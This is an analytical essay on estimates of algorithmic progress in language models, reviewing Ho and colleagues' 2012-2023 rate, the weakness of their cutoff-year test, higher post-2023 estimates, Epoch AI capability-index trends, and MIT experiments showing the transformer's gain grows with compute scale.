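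Ho describes how a rate estimated from only two models can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year. But the two companies may just have made different choices about compute, and the short gap between releases turns that difference into an absurd annual rate.

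### Counting data, and the revised interval

Some of the uncertainty comes from seemingly minor choices about how to handle the data. Ho and colleagues defined D as the size of the training dataset, but developers sometimes train on the same text several times. Counting every token processed, including repeats, shortened the halving time from 8.4 to 3.5 months, or almost 11× a year. This version dropped about 90 models because the number of repeats was unknown. When the team kept these models and assumed a single pass through the data, the halving time was 9.1 months. The intervals overlap widely, and Ho and colleagues consider the results consistent, but their handling of missing records changed the central estimate more than many of their other checks did.

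Changes in testing can also look like better software. Software progress lowered perplexity by about 10% a year on average. Reversing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 has about the same effect as one year of that progress, and switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered the perplexity of one older network by around 30%, as much as more than three years of average progress. Ho and colleagues expect such changes mostly to add noise. They doubt that testing practices changed fast enough to explain a 10% improvement every year, but accept that steady changes in one direction would inflate the estimate.

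Whitfill later found a bug in the code for Ho and colleagues' study. Correcting it changed the numbers little, according to Ho. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3× a year and gave the same interval as the conference paper, 1.5× to 64×. Over nine years, software quality would grow by a factor of 38 at the lower rate and about 2 × 10¹⁶ at the upper rate. Even this interval does not account for selection bias, and the rate implied by Whitfill's factor of nine, 1.12× a year, lies below it.

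## Do the data from 2012 to 2023 show a constant rate?

Ho and colleagues' main equation allows only one rate of software progress, so evidence that the rate was constant has to come from elsewhere. The theoretical case for a constant rate is reasonable, and the one direct test found no strong sign of a drastic speed-up. But the test was so weak that it could easily have missed a jump from less than 2× a year to more than 6×.

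### Reasons to expect a steady rate

With a couple of hundred noisy data points, it is reasonable to start by assuming a single rate. An equation with a separate rate for every year would need about ten more coefficients, and quirks of a few models could look like changes in the rate. Ho and colleagues report that the single-rate equation has an R² of about 0.91 for models left out of the fit, which means that its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in loss. Most of this accuracy comes from model size and training data, so it gives limited support for a single rate. Judging by the cross-validation errors, the same equation with no software progress at all would have an R² of about 0.88.

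Exponential growth in research could also produce progress that really is steady, even as ideas become harder to find. Suppose that software quality doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If that total doubles every year, so does quality, even though each doubling takes twice as much new research as the one before. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which take too much computation to explore on existing computers. Better hardware lets researchers explore more of them, and some beat the best existing methods, so steady improvement in hardware may lead to steady improvement in algorithms.

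Both arguments depend on inputs having grown steadily, and it isn't clear that they did. Ho and colleagues' stylised chart of the period shows training compute rising sharply around 2018 and 2019 before returning to its earlier growth rate. If compute for experiments followed a similar path, the same reasoning would imply a burst of software progress.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only about 13% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to Gopher in 2021. This drop might suggest that algorithmic progress slowed. In *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an MIT CSAIL news article about the study, co-author Tamay Besiroglu says that innovation did not necessarily slow down. He prefers the explanation that algorithms kept improving at "a roughly constant rate" while developers increased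 compute faster.

He may be right, but we can't tell from these percentages, because they come from the fitted equation, in which software improves at the same rate every year. Slower innovation therefore can't explain a falling share in that calculation, even if innovation did slow.

### The cutoff-year test

Ho and colleagues also tested directly for a single change in the rate. They added a dummy variable to their preferred equation, set to 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later models. This let the halving time differ between the two groups. They repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020.

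The median estimated rate of progress was higher after the cutoff in all five cases. The difference was very large for 2017 but mostly marginal for the other years. The team concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes. They also cited the slight rise in the estimated rate after 2018 as a reason to doubt that progress slowed after the transformer arrived.

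The five comparisons reuse the same models, so their agreement is less persuasive than it would be if they were independent. Models from before 2016 are always in the early group, and models from 2020 onwards are always in the late group. A few unusual models at either end of the period could shift all five results in the same direction.

The 2017 result is hard to attribute to the transformer, even though researchers introduced it that year. The earliest decoder-only transformer in the data, the kind used in the GPT models, dates from 2018, so it and its successors fall after the cutoff whether the cutoff is 2017 or 2018. Moving the cutoff by a year regroups only the models published during 2017, yet this removes most of the difference. Something else may have improved in 2017, or the result may depend on a small number of models. The second possibility is serious because Ho and colleagues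 had relatively little data from before 2017.

Changes in measurement could also look like changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues think the switch from whole words to pieces of words probably appears in the data as a one-time improvement around the first GPT model. The absence of Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data had the opposite effect. Neither effect has much to do with how quickly software was improving, but both occurred near the cutoffs the team tested.

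### What the test could have missed

A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. Finding no change is good evidence of a constant rate only when the power is high. To support a constant rate, the test would need to show that the difference between the early and late rates lies within a narrow range around zero.

A rough illustration, which is not a result from Ho and colleagues, shows how large a change in the rate might go unnoticed. Their interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the whole period corresponds to growth of 1.8× to 6.3× a year. Suppose a cutoff divides the models evenly and each half gives a separate estimate of the rate. Each estimate is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the original because it uses half as many models. The difference between the two estimates is another 1.4 times as uncertain, or about twice as uncertain as the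 original average.

The difference would have to be as large as the width of the entire original interval, with both measured in continuous rates, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A jump from 1.8× to 6.3× a year would be just large enough. Software quality would then grow 19-fold in the first five years and almost 10,000-fold in the next five. The test would detect even this jump only about half the time, because noise would push the estimated difference below the threshold as often as above it.

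The real power could be somewhat lower, because each half covers fewer years and its rate is therefore harder to estimate, or somewhat higher, because the two halves can share the same scaling exponents, which makes their rates easier to compare. The conference version of the study by Ho and colleagues has a wider interval, 2 to 22 months, which would make the test look even weaker.

Year-by-year changes are even harder to see. The preferred equation has an average squared error of 0.0486, so its prediction of a single model's loss is typically off by about 0.22. A year of average software progress lowers loss by about 0.105, so the typical error is as large as about two years of progress. Averaging the errors of 16 models published in the same year would reduce this to about half a year of progress if the errors were independent. But Ho and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.45 between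 the errors of models from the same paper, so averaging several models from one paper reduces the error less than averaging the same number from different papers.

The test can also miss a large change because it allows only one break. For example, software quality might grow 2× a year for three years, 8× a year for the next three and 2× a year for the last three. A cutoff halfway through the fast years would give both sides the same average rate, so even perfect data would show no difference. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation's structure is unsuited to finding fine-grained speed-ups or slowdowns.

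The estimate that leaves out transformers has a similar problem. If older designs had improved at the same pace as the field as a whole, this would be some evidence that the transformer did not cause a burst of progress. The estimated halving time for the 127 models that were not transformers is 8.8 months, close to the main estimate of 8.4, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence because the interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Taken literally, that interval includes arbitrarily fast improvement and arbitrarily fast decline, and excludes only rates close to zero. This odd result arises because halving times become infinite as progress approaches zero.

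In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that he does not know how fast software was improving before the recent growth of post-training.

### Scaling exponents that change over time

Software could also improve by making additional parameters or training data more useful, which would change the scaling exponents. Some of Ho and colleagues' equations allow for this. The table gives the lowest cross-validation error for each type of equation:

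| Software progress in the equation | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant rate, fixed exponents (preferred version) | 0.0486 |
| Constant rate, exponents that drift with time | 0.0486 |
| Constant rate, different exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No software progress | 0.0631 |

The first two equations predict equally well, so the data do not single out a constant exponential with fixed exponents. However, an equation in which only the exponents drift predicts much less accurately. When Ho and colleagues allowed both kinds of progress, the constant rate accounted for most of it, and they concluded that any improvement in the exponents had been negligible.

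The comparison may have been a weak test for drift, though. The equations add a coefficient times the logarithm of the year to each exponent. If this means the calendar year, as the same symbol does elsewhere in the paper, the logarithm rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023. Raising the data exponent from 0.040 to 0.050 over that period would require a coefficient of about 1.8. The estimated coefficients, around 0.001 to 0.01, would change the exponents by less than 0.0001. Even a modest drift is therefore hard to represent with an equation in this form, especially with a penalty on large coefficients.

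None of the equations in the table allows for bursts of progress, either. A better comparison would include an equation with several rates, but the data are probably too noisy to estimate them. Erdil and Besiroglu had the same difficulty with image classifiers, so their fixed yearly rate is not independent evidence that the rate is constant.

### Progress in other kinds of algorithm

Computer science has a longer record of algorithmic improvement. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each a group of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

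Around half of the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found an algorithm whose number of steps didn't grow exponentially. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent improvements" with the smooth progress of computer hardware.

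Progress was especially uneven in the example of optimal binary search trees, which arrange data so that a computer can look items up quickly. The obvious method takes exponentially many steps. In 1971, Donald Knuth reduced this to roughly the cube of the problem size, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found a method whose steps grow only slightly faster than the problem itself. No exact method has done better since. An average from before 1971 to the present would show steady progress through decades that had none. A single discovery that makes an algorithm a million times faster averages out to 1.4× a year over 40 years.

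Combining many families smooths out some of these jumps, but the combined rate was not constant either. In the 1970s, researchers improved on 34% of the families already known. The share fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits or because the easier discoveries had already been made.

Sherry and Thompson's results are only an analogy for AI. They studied exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the correct answer, and could compare them mathematically. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that machine learning has no equivalent calculation, because in general no one can say in advance how many training steps a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Sherry and Thompson also counted improvements in a way that favours large jumps. A training method that cuts compute by 20% at every scale adds to A, but a comparable saving in a sorting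 algorithm would not count as an improvement in their data.

Whether AI software quality grew smoothly depends partly on how many innovations contributed to it. If 25 equally valuable improvements arrive at random in an average year, the total will typically vary by about 20% from year to year. If one large improvement arrives every two years on average, most years will have none. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that a few innovations account for most of the gains it can explain, and concludes that progress looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". It also describes how uneven innovation could produce a steady measured rate. If a method saves more compute in larger training runs, its benefit grows as developers scale up, even without new inventions.

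## Has software progress sped up since 2023?

Most estimates that use models from 2023 onwards put software progress at 6× to 20× a year, compared with about 3× a year for 2012 to 2023. The gap is weak evidence of a speed-up, because the newer estimates measure capability differently and include kinds of progress that the 2012 to 2023 estimate left out. Capability scores are better evidence, since the best models' scores have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. Better software is probably part of the reason, but the size of its contribution depends on how much compute was used in training, which companies don't disclose.

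### Estimates from recent models

Ho, Denain and colleagues used their combined benchmark scale to estimate software progress in several ways. Their main method starts from a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is software quality. To estimate k, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. The team then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Software progress is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

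The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, and the results differ between model families. The first two Llama generations imply rates of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The 95% intervals for the three range from 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Their second method estimates the effects of compute and release date together, using all the models. It gave 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×). The third, the threshold method, gave estimates from 2× to 400×. The 300× and 400× estimates come from two overlapping bands in the middle of the capability scale. The two highest bands, which models reached most recently, gave only 2×.

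The team also estimated k from all the models while ignoring their dates. This makes k too high, because later models have both more compute and better software. The estimate of software progress then fell to 2.7× a year. So the same dataset can give 2.7× or 20×, depending on how one estimates the effect of compute, which is a wider gap than between the old estimate of 3× and the newer ones of around 10×.

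Aaron Scher got even higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He applied the threshold method at a series of levels on this index, fitting a line at each. The median slope for 2023 to 2025 was 16× a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was about 60×. Overall, he expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

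One critic objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a level of capability, the next model to reach it looks like a huge advance. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim.

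Still, the problem the critic described does occur in the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one of the levels about a week after Grok 3, apparently with much less compute, which distorts the rate in the same way as comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass each of the four lowest levels. Weaker models that used less compute had probably passed some of them already, but Scher had no compute estimates or scores for those models. Starting those lines from GPT-4 makes the later reductions in compute look too large. The median (16×) is less sensitive to such cases than the average (60×), which is a reason to prefer it.

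### One large step or a faster pace

Some of the recent progress may come from a single innovation, reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that these models reduced the training compute needed by roughly a factor of ten on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. A summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". The estimated gain from the transformer was 7.2×.

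A one-time gain of this size can look like a faster rate. Suppose ordinary software progress continued at 3× a year for three years and reasoning models added a single tenfold gain. Software quality would grow 270-fold, an average of 6.5× a year. That average is close to the main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues, although the ordinary rate never changed. In the fourth year, progress would return to 3×, and a forecaster who had extended the 6.5× average would overestimate it by a factor of two.

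In his February 2026 explainer for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year after accounting for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He added that his answer might change from day to day. His evidence includes a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this he calculates a gain of about 2× to 5× a year. He also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that includes some gains from post-training but comes to only 3× a year.

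| Estimate | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, k from Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, threshold method | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, median across capability levels | 16× | |
| Scher, overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
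| Ho, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

### Why 3× and 10× are hard to compare

The revised interval for the 2012 to 2023 estimate is 1.5× to 64×, which contains all of Ho's interval for recent years. The two studies measured different things, but even if they had measured the same thing, the data would be compatible with no change or a slowdown.

The older estimate used a model's loss when predicting text, and the newer ones use benchmark scores. Training a model on mathematics problems can greatly raise its score on a mathematics test without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Developers may also tune their models to the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, equal to two or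 three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that tuning is not the main explanation, although a company can tune for a benchmark without publishing its score.

Post-training is a bigger difference. The 2012 to 2023 estimate left it out, whereas the newer ones include at least part of it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, once put progress in post-training at 3× a year. Epoch AI notes that this was an informal estimate with no reasoning behind it, but it works as an illustration. If the first stage of training improves by 3× a year and post-training by another 3×, the total is 9×, close to Ho's best guess. The total rate would then have risen when post-training became important, even though the rate of progress in the first stage stayed the same.

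Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to answering. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40× a year. But it writes so much more text per answer that it costs more to run. These estimates leave out the extra compute used for answering, which offsets some of the saving in training.

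Finally, catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, meaning the improvement that better software brings to the most capable models. A company that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable, may have read how others achieved it, and can train on the output of stronger models. None of this helps the company in the lead. Scher makes the same distinction and presents his figures as estimates of catch-up progress only. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but companies often don't say which models they distilled. (Including the known ones changed the estimate from 6× to 5×.)

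### Capability has risen faster since 2024

A trend in capability avoids some of these problems, because one method scores all the models over the whole period. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Aigazine, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 afterwards, which is about 90% faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The index's units are arbitrary, but Epoch AI explains that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. This relies on a point representing the same improvement at 160 as at 125, which depends on the S-shaped curves that link capability to benchmark scores.

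Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up more systematically, using four measures: the index itself, a combined mathematics score, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, and the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each one predicted the following six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test.

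On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was about two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves predicted progress nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

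By September 2026, Epoch AI had the leading reasoning models improving by 14 points a year, against 6 points for earlier models of other kinds. The scores it published also allow a rougher comparison between individual record-setting models:

| Models compared | Period | Change in score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | March 2023 to February 2024 | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 |
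| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | February 2024 to February 2025 | 126.5 to 137.6 | 11 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro | September 2024 to December 2025 | 136.6 to 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 | 15 |

Progress was much faster in the second row than in the first, though neither row includes a reasoning model. This fits a break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and suggests that reasoning models can't be the whole explanation for the speedup. However, the comparison depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. At the lower end, the first row would show a rise of 6 points a year.

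The last two rows show the same pace. Capability growth sped up in 2024 and then held steady, with no sign of further acceleration up to the middle of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 166, close to the existing trend. The continued pace also counts against the idea that reasoning models gave a single boost. A single boost would have made the line jump and then return to its old slope, but two years later the slope was still steeper.

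The most recent scores are harder to interpret because Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index in November 2026. The new version adds Bayesian modelling, which gives each score a probability distribution instead of a single best-fitting value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page. Globaia, a site that charts the index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 that month. The September trend predicted about 168, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range.

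This could be the beginning of a steeper climb, but the same chart puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in Epoch AI's September data, so the scale may have moved. A lower score for GPT-4 would also make early progress look faster and the speed-up in 2024 smaller, unless other early scores fell with it. Scores are also less precise at the top of the range. In a toy model of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* finds that a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems fixes a model's capability to within about 0.75 points. At 95% the uncertainty is about 4 points, because further gains in capability barely change the score. A six-point jump based on nearly exhausted benchmarks could easily be smaller or larger than it looks.

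### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how quickly their scale would reveal a speed-up. They simulated a history in which capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, then rose faster. From this they generated noisy benchmark scores for hundreds of imaginary models, each tested on only a quarter of the benchmarks. They then tried to recover the change from the scores alone, by fitting two straight lines to the best models and estimating where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

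With a moderate amount of noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. On average, the procedure also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the histories generated without one.

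An alarm is therefore modest evidence of a real acceleration. For example, if someone thinks a doubling of the pace is as likely as no change, and the procedure never misses a real doubling, an alarm should raise their probability of a real acceleration from 50% to about 72%. It would be unwise to base a major decision on such an alarm.

On the real data, the procedure placed a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new slope is 1.95 times as steep as the old one, just short of the threshold. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. METR's time horizons changed similarly in 2024, when their doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four. The agreement between the two measures makes a false alarm less likely, though both depend on many of the same models.

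Noticing that software progress has sped up would take longer, because the procedure detects changes in capability and a researcher would still have to find out how much compute went into the new models.

### From faster capability to faster software

Capability can rise faster because software improves faster, because training compute grows faster, or both. A 90% faster rise in capability also doesn't mean 90% more software progress, as an illustration shows. Suppose that training compute used to grow by 5× a year and software quality by 3×, so that effective compute grew by 15×. Suppose too that each tenfold increase in effective compute always adds the same number of points to the index. For the index to rise 90% faster, the continuous growth rate of effective compute must be 1.9 times as high. Effective compute then grows by 15^1.9, or about 172× a year. The growth that software has to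 supply depends on what happened to compute:

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in software quality per year |
|---|---|
| 2× | 86× |
| 5× | 34× |
| 10× | 17× |
| 20× | 8.6× |
| 57× | 3× |

If compute kept growing 5× a year, software progress must have sped up from 3× to 34× a year. But it may have sped up much less, or not at all, if compute grew much faster than outsiders thought.

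Post-training is the obvious place to look for uncounted compute, since companies publish little about it. It could account for a lot of unseen growth for a year or two, but not much longer. Suppose outsiders see only the first stage of training, which grows at 5× a year, while total training compute grows at 10×. Post-training would then have to go from almost nothing to half of the total after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three. For the last row of the table to be right, post-training would have to reach more than 90% of the total within a single year.

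Spending also limits how fast training compute can have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising by about 4× a year and OpenAI's by about 3×. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, and chips get cheaper, so training compute could grow somewhat faster than spending. But growth of 20× or 57× a year for two years would be very hard to fund with such budgets.

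Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released just over five months earlier, because it concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the index, a gap of 0.56 units on the scale by Ho, Denain and colleagues. With their average k of 0.168, closing that gap using GPT-4.5's methods would have taken about 28 times as much compute. Since GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the measured gain in software quality is more than 28×.

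This comparison mostly reflects the switch from an older way of building models to a newer one, rather than five months of progress. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, built the newer way, was already more capable than GPT-4.5 two months before GPT-4.5 came out. Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5 had.

GPT-5 makes it harder to attribute the rise in capability to faster growth in compute. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which would put the period nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Software, including post-training, has probably improved faster since 2024 than before. The figure of 34× is much less certain, because it is higher than most of the direct estimates and assumes that capability always rises by the same amount for each tenfold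 increase in effective compute. If reasoning models gain more capability from each increase, the same rise in the index requires less growth in effective compute.

(A related figure, from a September 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the price of AI is falling 13× a year. It is not an estimate of software quality, since prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and savings in running finished models.)

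### AI systems as researchers

The rate may also rise in future, because AI systems now help to write the code and run the experiments that improve AI software. If this help grows quickly, the amount of research will grow faster than the number of researchers, and a rate measured before the help began will underestimate later progress.

Some data from OpenAI suggest a speedup. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and estimated the effort each piece of code would have required. The share of working days on which a contributor completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But producing more code for a coding tool is different from finding better ways to train models.

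Other evidence suggests that AI systems are not yet replacing researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic looked for an effect on the pace of progress and reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026. A smaller effect could still exist, because twofold is a large increase. If it means twice the continuous growth rate, software progress would have to go from 3× to 9× a year, and AI help that raised the rate to 5× would not count.

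## Can one rate cover models of every size and every kind of improvement?

A single rate has a clear meaning only if each improvement saves the same fraction of compute in every training run and on every task. Experiments suggest that the transformer, probably the most important change in language models since 2012, saves far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions may therefore come from the transformer saving more compute as training runs grow. Better training data doesn't fit a single rate either, because its effect varies from task to task.

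### When the scaling curve becomes steeper

A method that makes the scaling curve steeper saves a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's explainer, a curve could also become shallower.

Suppose that loss, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, falls as a power of training compute, C. To match a new model that used C, a developer with the old methods needs compute proportional to C^(new exponent / old exponent). Dividing by C gives the gain:

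compute efficiency gain = constant × C^(new exponent / old exponent − 1)

If the old and new exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If the new exponent is 40% larger, the gain grows as C^0.4, where C is compute, so it increases about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

The formula "effective compute = A × training compute" can't represent improvements whose benefit depends on scale, because A depends on the date but not on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller accounting of A would include this dependence.

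### The transformer experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce the algorithmic gains of 2012 to 2023 by experiment. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping in older components one at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

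| Change | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs of each block of the network instead of its outputs | 1.87× |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

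Even these small gains do not multiply. The team built a "retro" transformer with four of its components reverted to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The likely reason is that the parts of a design suit each other. The team compares a single old component to a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. (The figure of 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7×, so it is not precise either.)

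Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains change with scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, along with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language models before the transformer. The loss curves of the modern and retro transformers had almost the same slope, so the four newer components seem to save the same fraction of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's curve was shallower. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A later revision of the paper, which included larger LSTMs, gives 7.9× and 29× at the same two levels of loss.

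Ho and colleagues estimated statistically that the transformer gave a 7.2× gain, assuming that the gain was the same at every scale. This figure is close to the one the MIT team measured with tiny amounts of compute, but most of the models in Ho's data used far more.

The other scale-dependent change is the rebalancing of model size and data. In 2020, the OpenAI researcher Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend relatively little of the increase on extra data. In 2022, the Chinchilla researchers found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. They did not train models to test this. The waste is small at the scales that Kaplan's team studied and grows at larger ones. The gain from rebalancing therefore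 depends on scale even though the exponents don't change.

The calculation also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan scaling laws until 2022 and the Chinchilla ones afterwards. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which the developers used.

### Two totals from one paper

At small scale, the gains that the MIT team measured and those it took from other studies together come to less than 100×, far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2014 to 2023. To see whether scale could explain the difference, the team extended its fitted curves to the amount of compute used for recent models.

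The paper's November 2025 version gives a total gain of over 20,000× at the compute level of 2025 models, which is the figure Anson Ho's explainer quotes. The revised version gives 3,360× at the compute level of 2023 models.

| | First version, 2025 compute | First version, 2023 compute | Revised version, 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 846× | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | nearly 10× | 3.7× | 3.7× |
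| Other improvements | about 2.6× | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 21,400× | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Transformer's share of the total, in logarithms | 68% | 74% | 72% |

Using 2023 compute instead of 2025 compute cuts the total to about a third, and the revised fits then halve it. The revised total works out to about 2.1× a year over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the revised total, and the transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88%. These two changes also show how scale can produce apparent progress. Developers had known about both by 2022, but in the first version their combined gain rises from about 2,700× in 2023 to more than 8,000× in 2025, solely because the amount of compute changed.

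### Software progress without new software

A rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows how large this effect could be. When compute rose 30-fold, from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the transformer's measured advantage rose about fourfold, from 6.3× to 26×. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, the exponent is ln(4.1) / ln(30), or about 0.42. If training compute then grows 5× a year, the advantage over an LSTM grows by 5^0.42, or about 2× a year, with no new invention. The revised measurements imply an exponent of about 0.38 and growth of 1.85× a year.

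The team's own extrapolation is slower. It assumes that compute grows 4.2× a year, which makes the advantage of ever larger modern transformers over the LSTM grow 63% a year. These hypothetical transformers use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Compared with ordinary transformers instead, they have a constant 2× advantage, so the growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, but a long historical series usually compares new models with old methods, and a forecaster who wants to know how much better next year's models will be needs a comparison with current methods.

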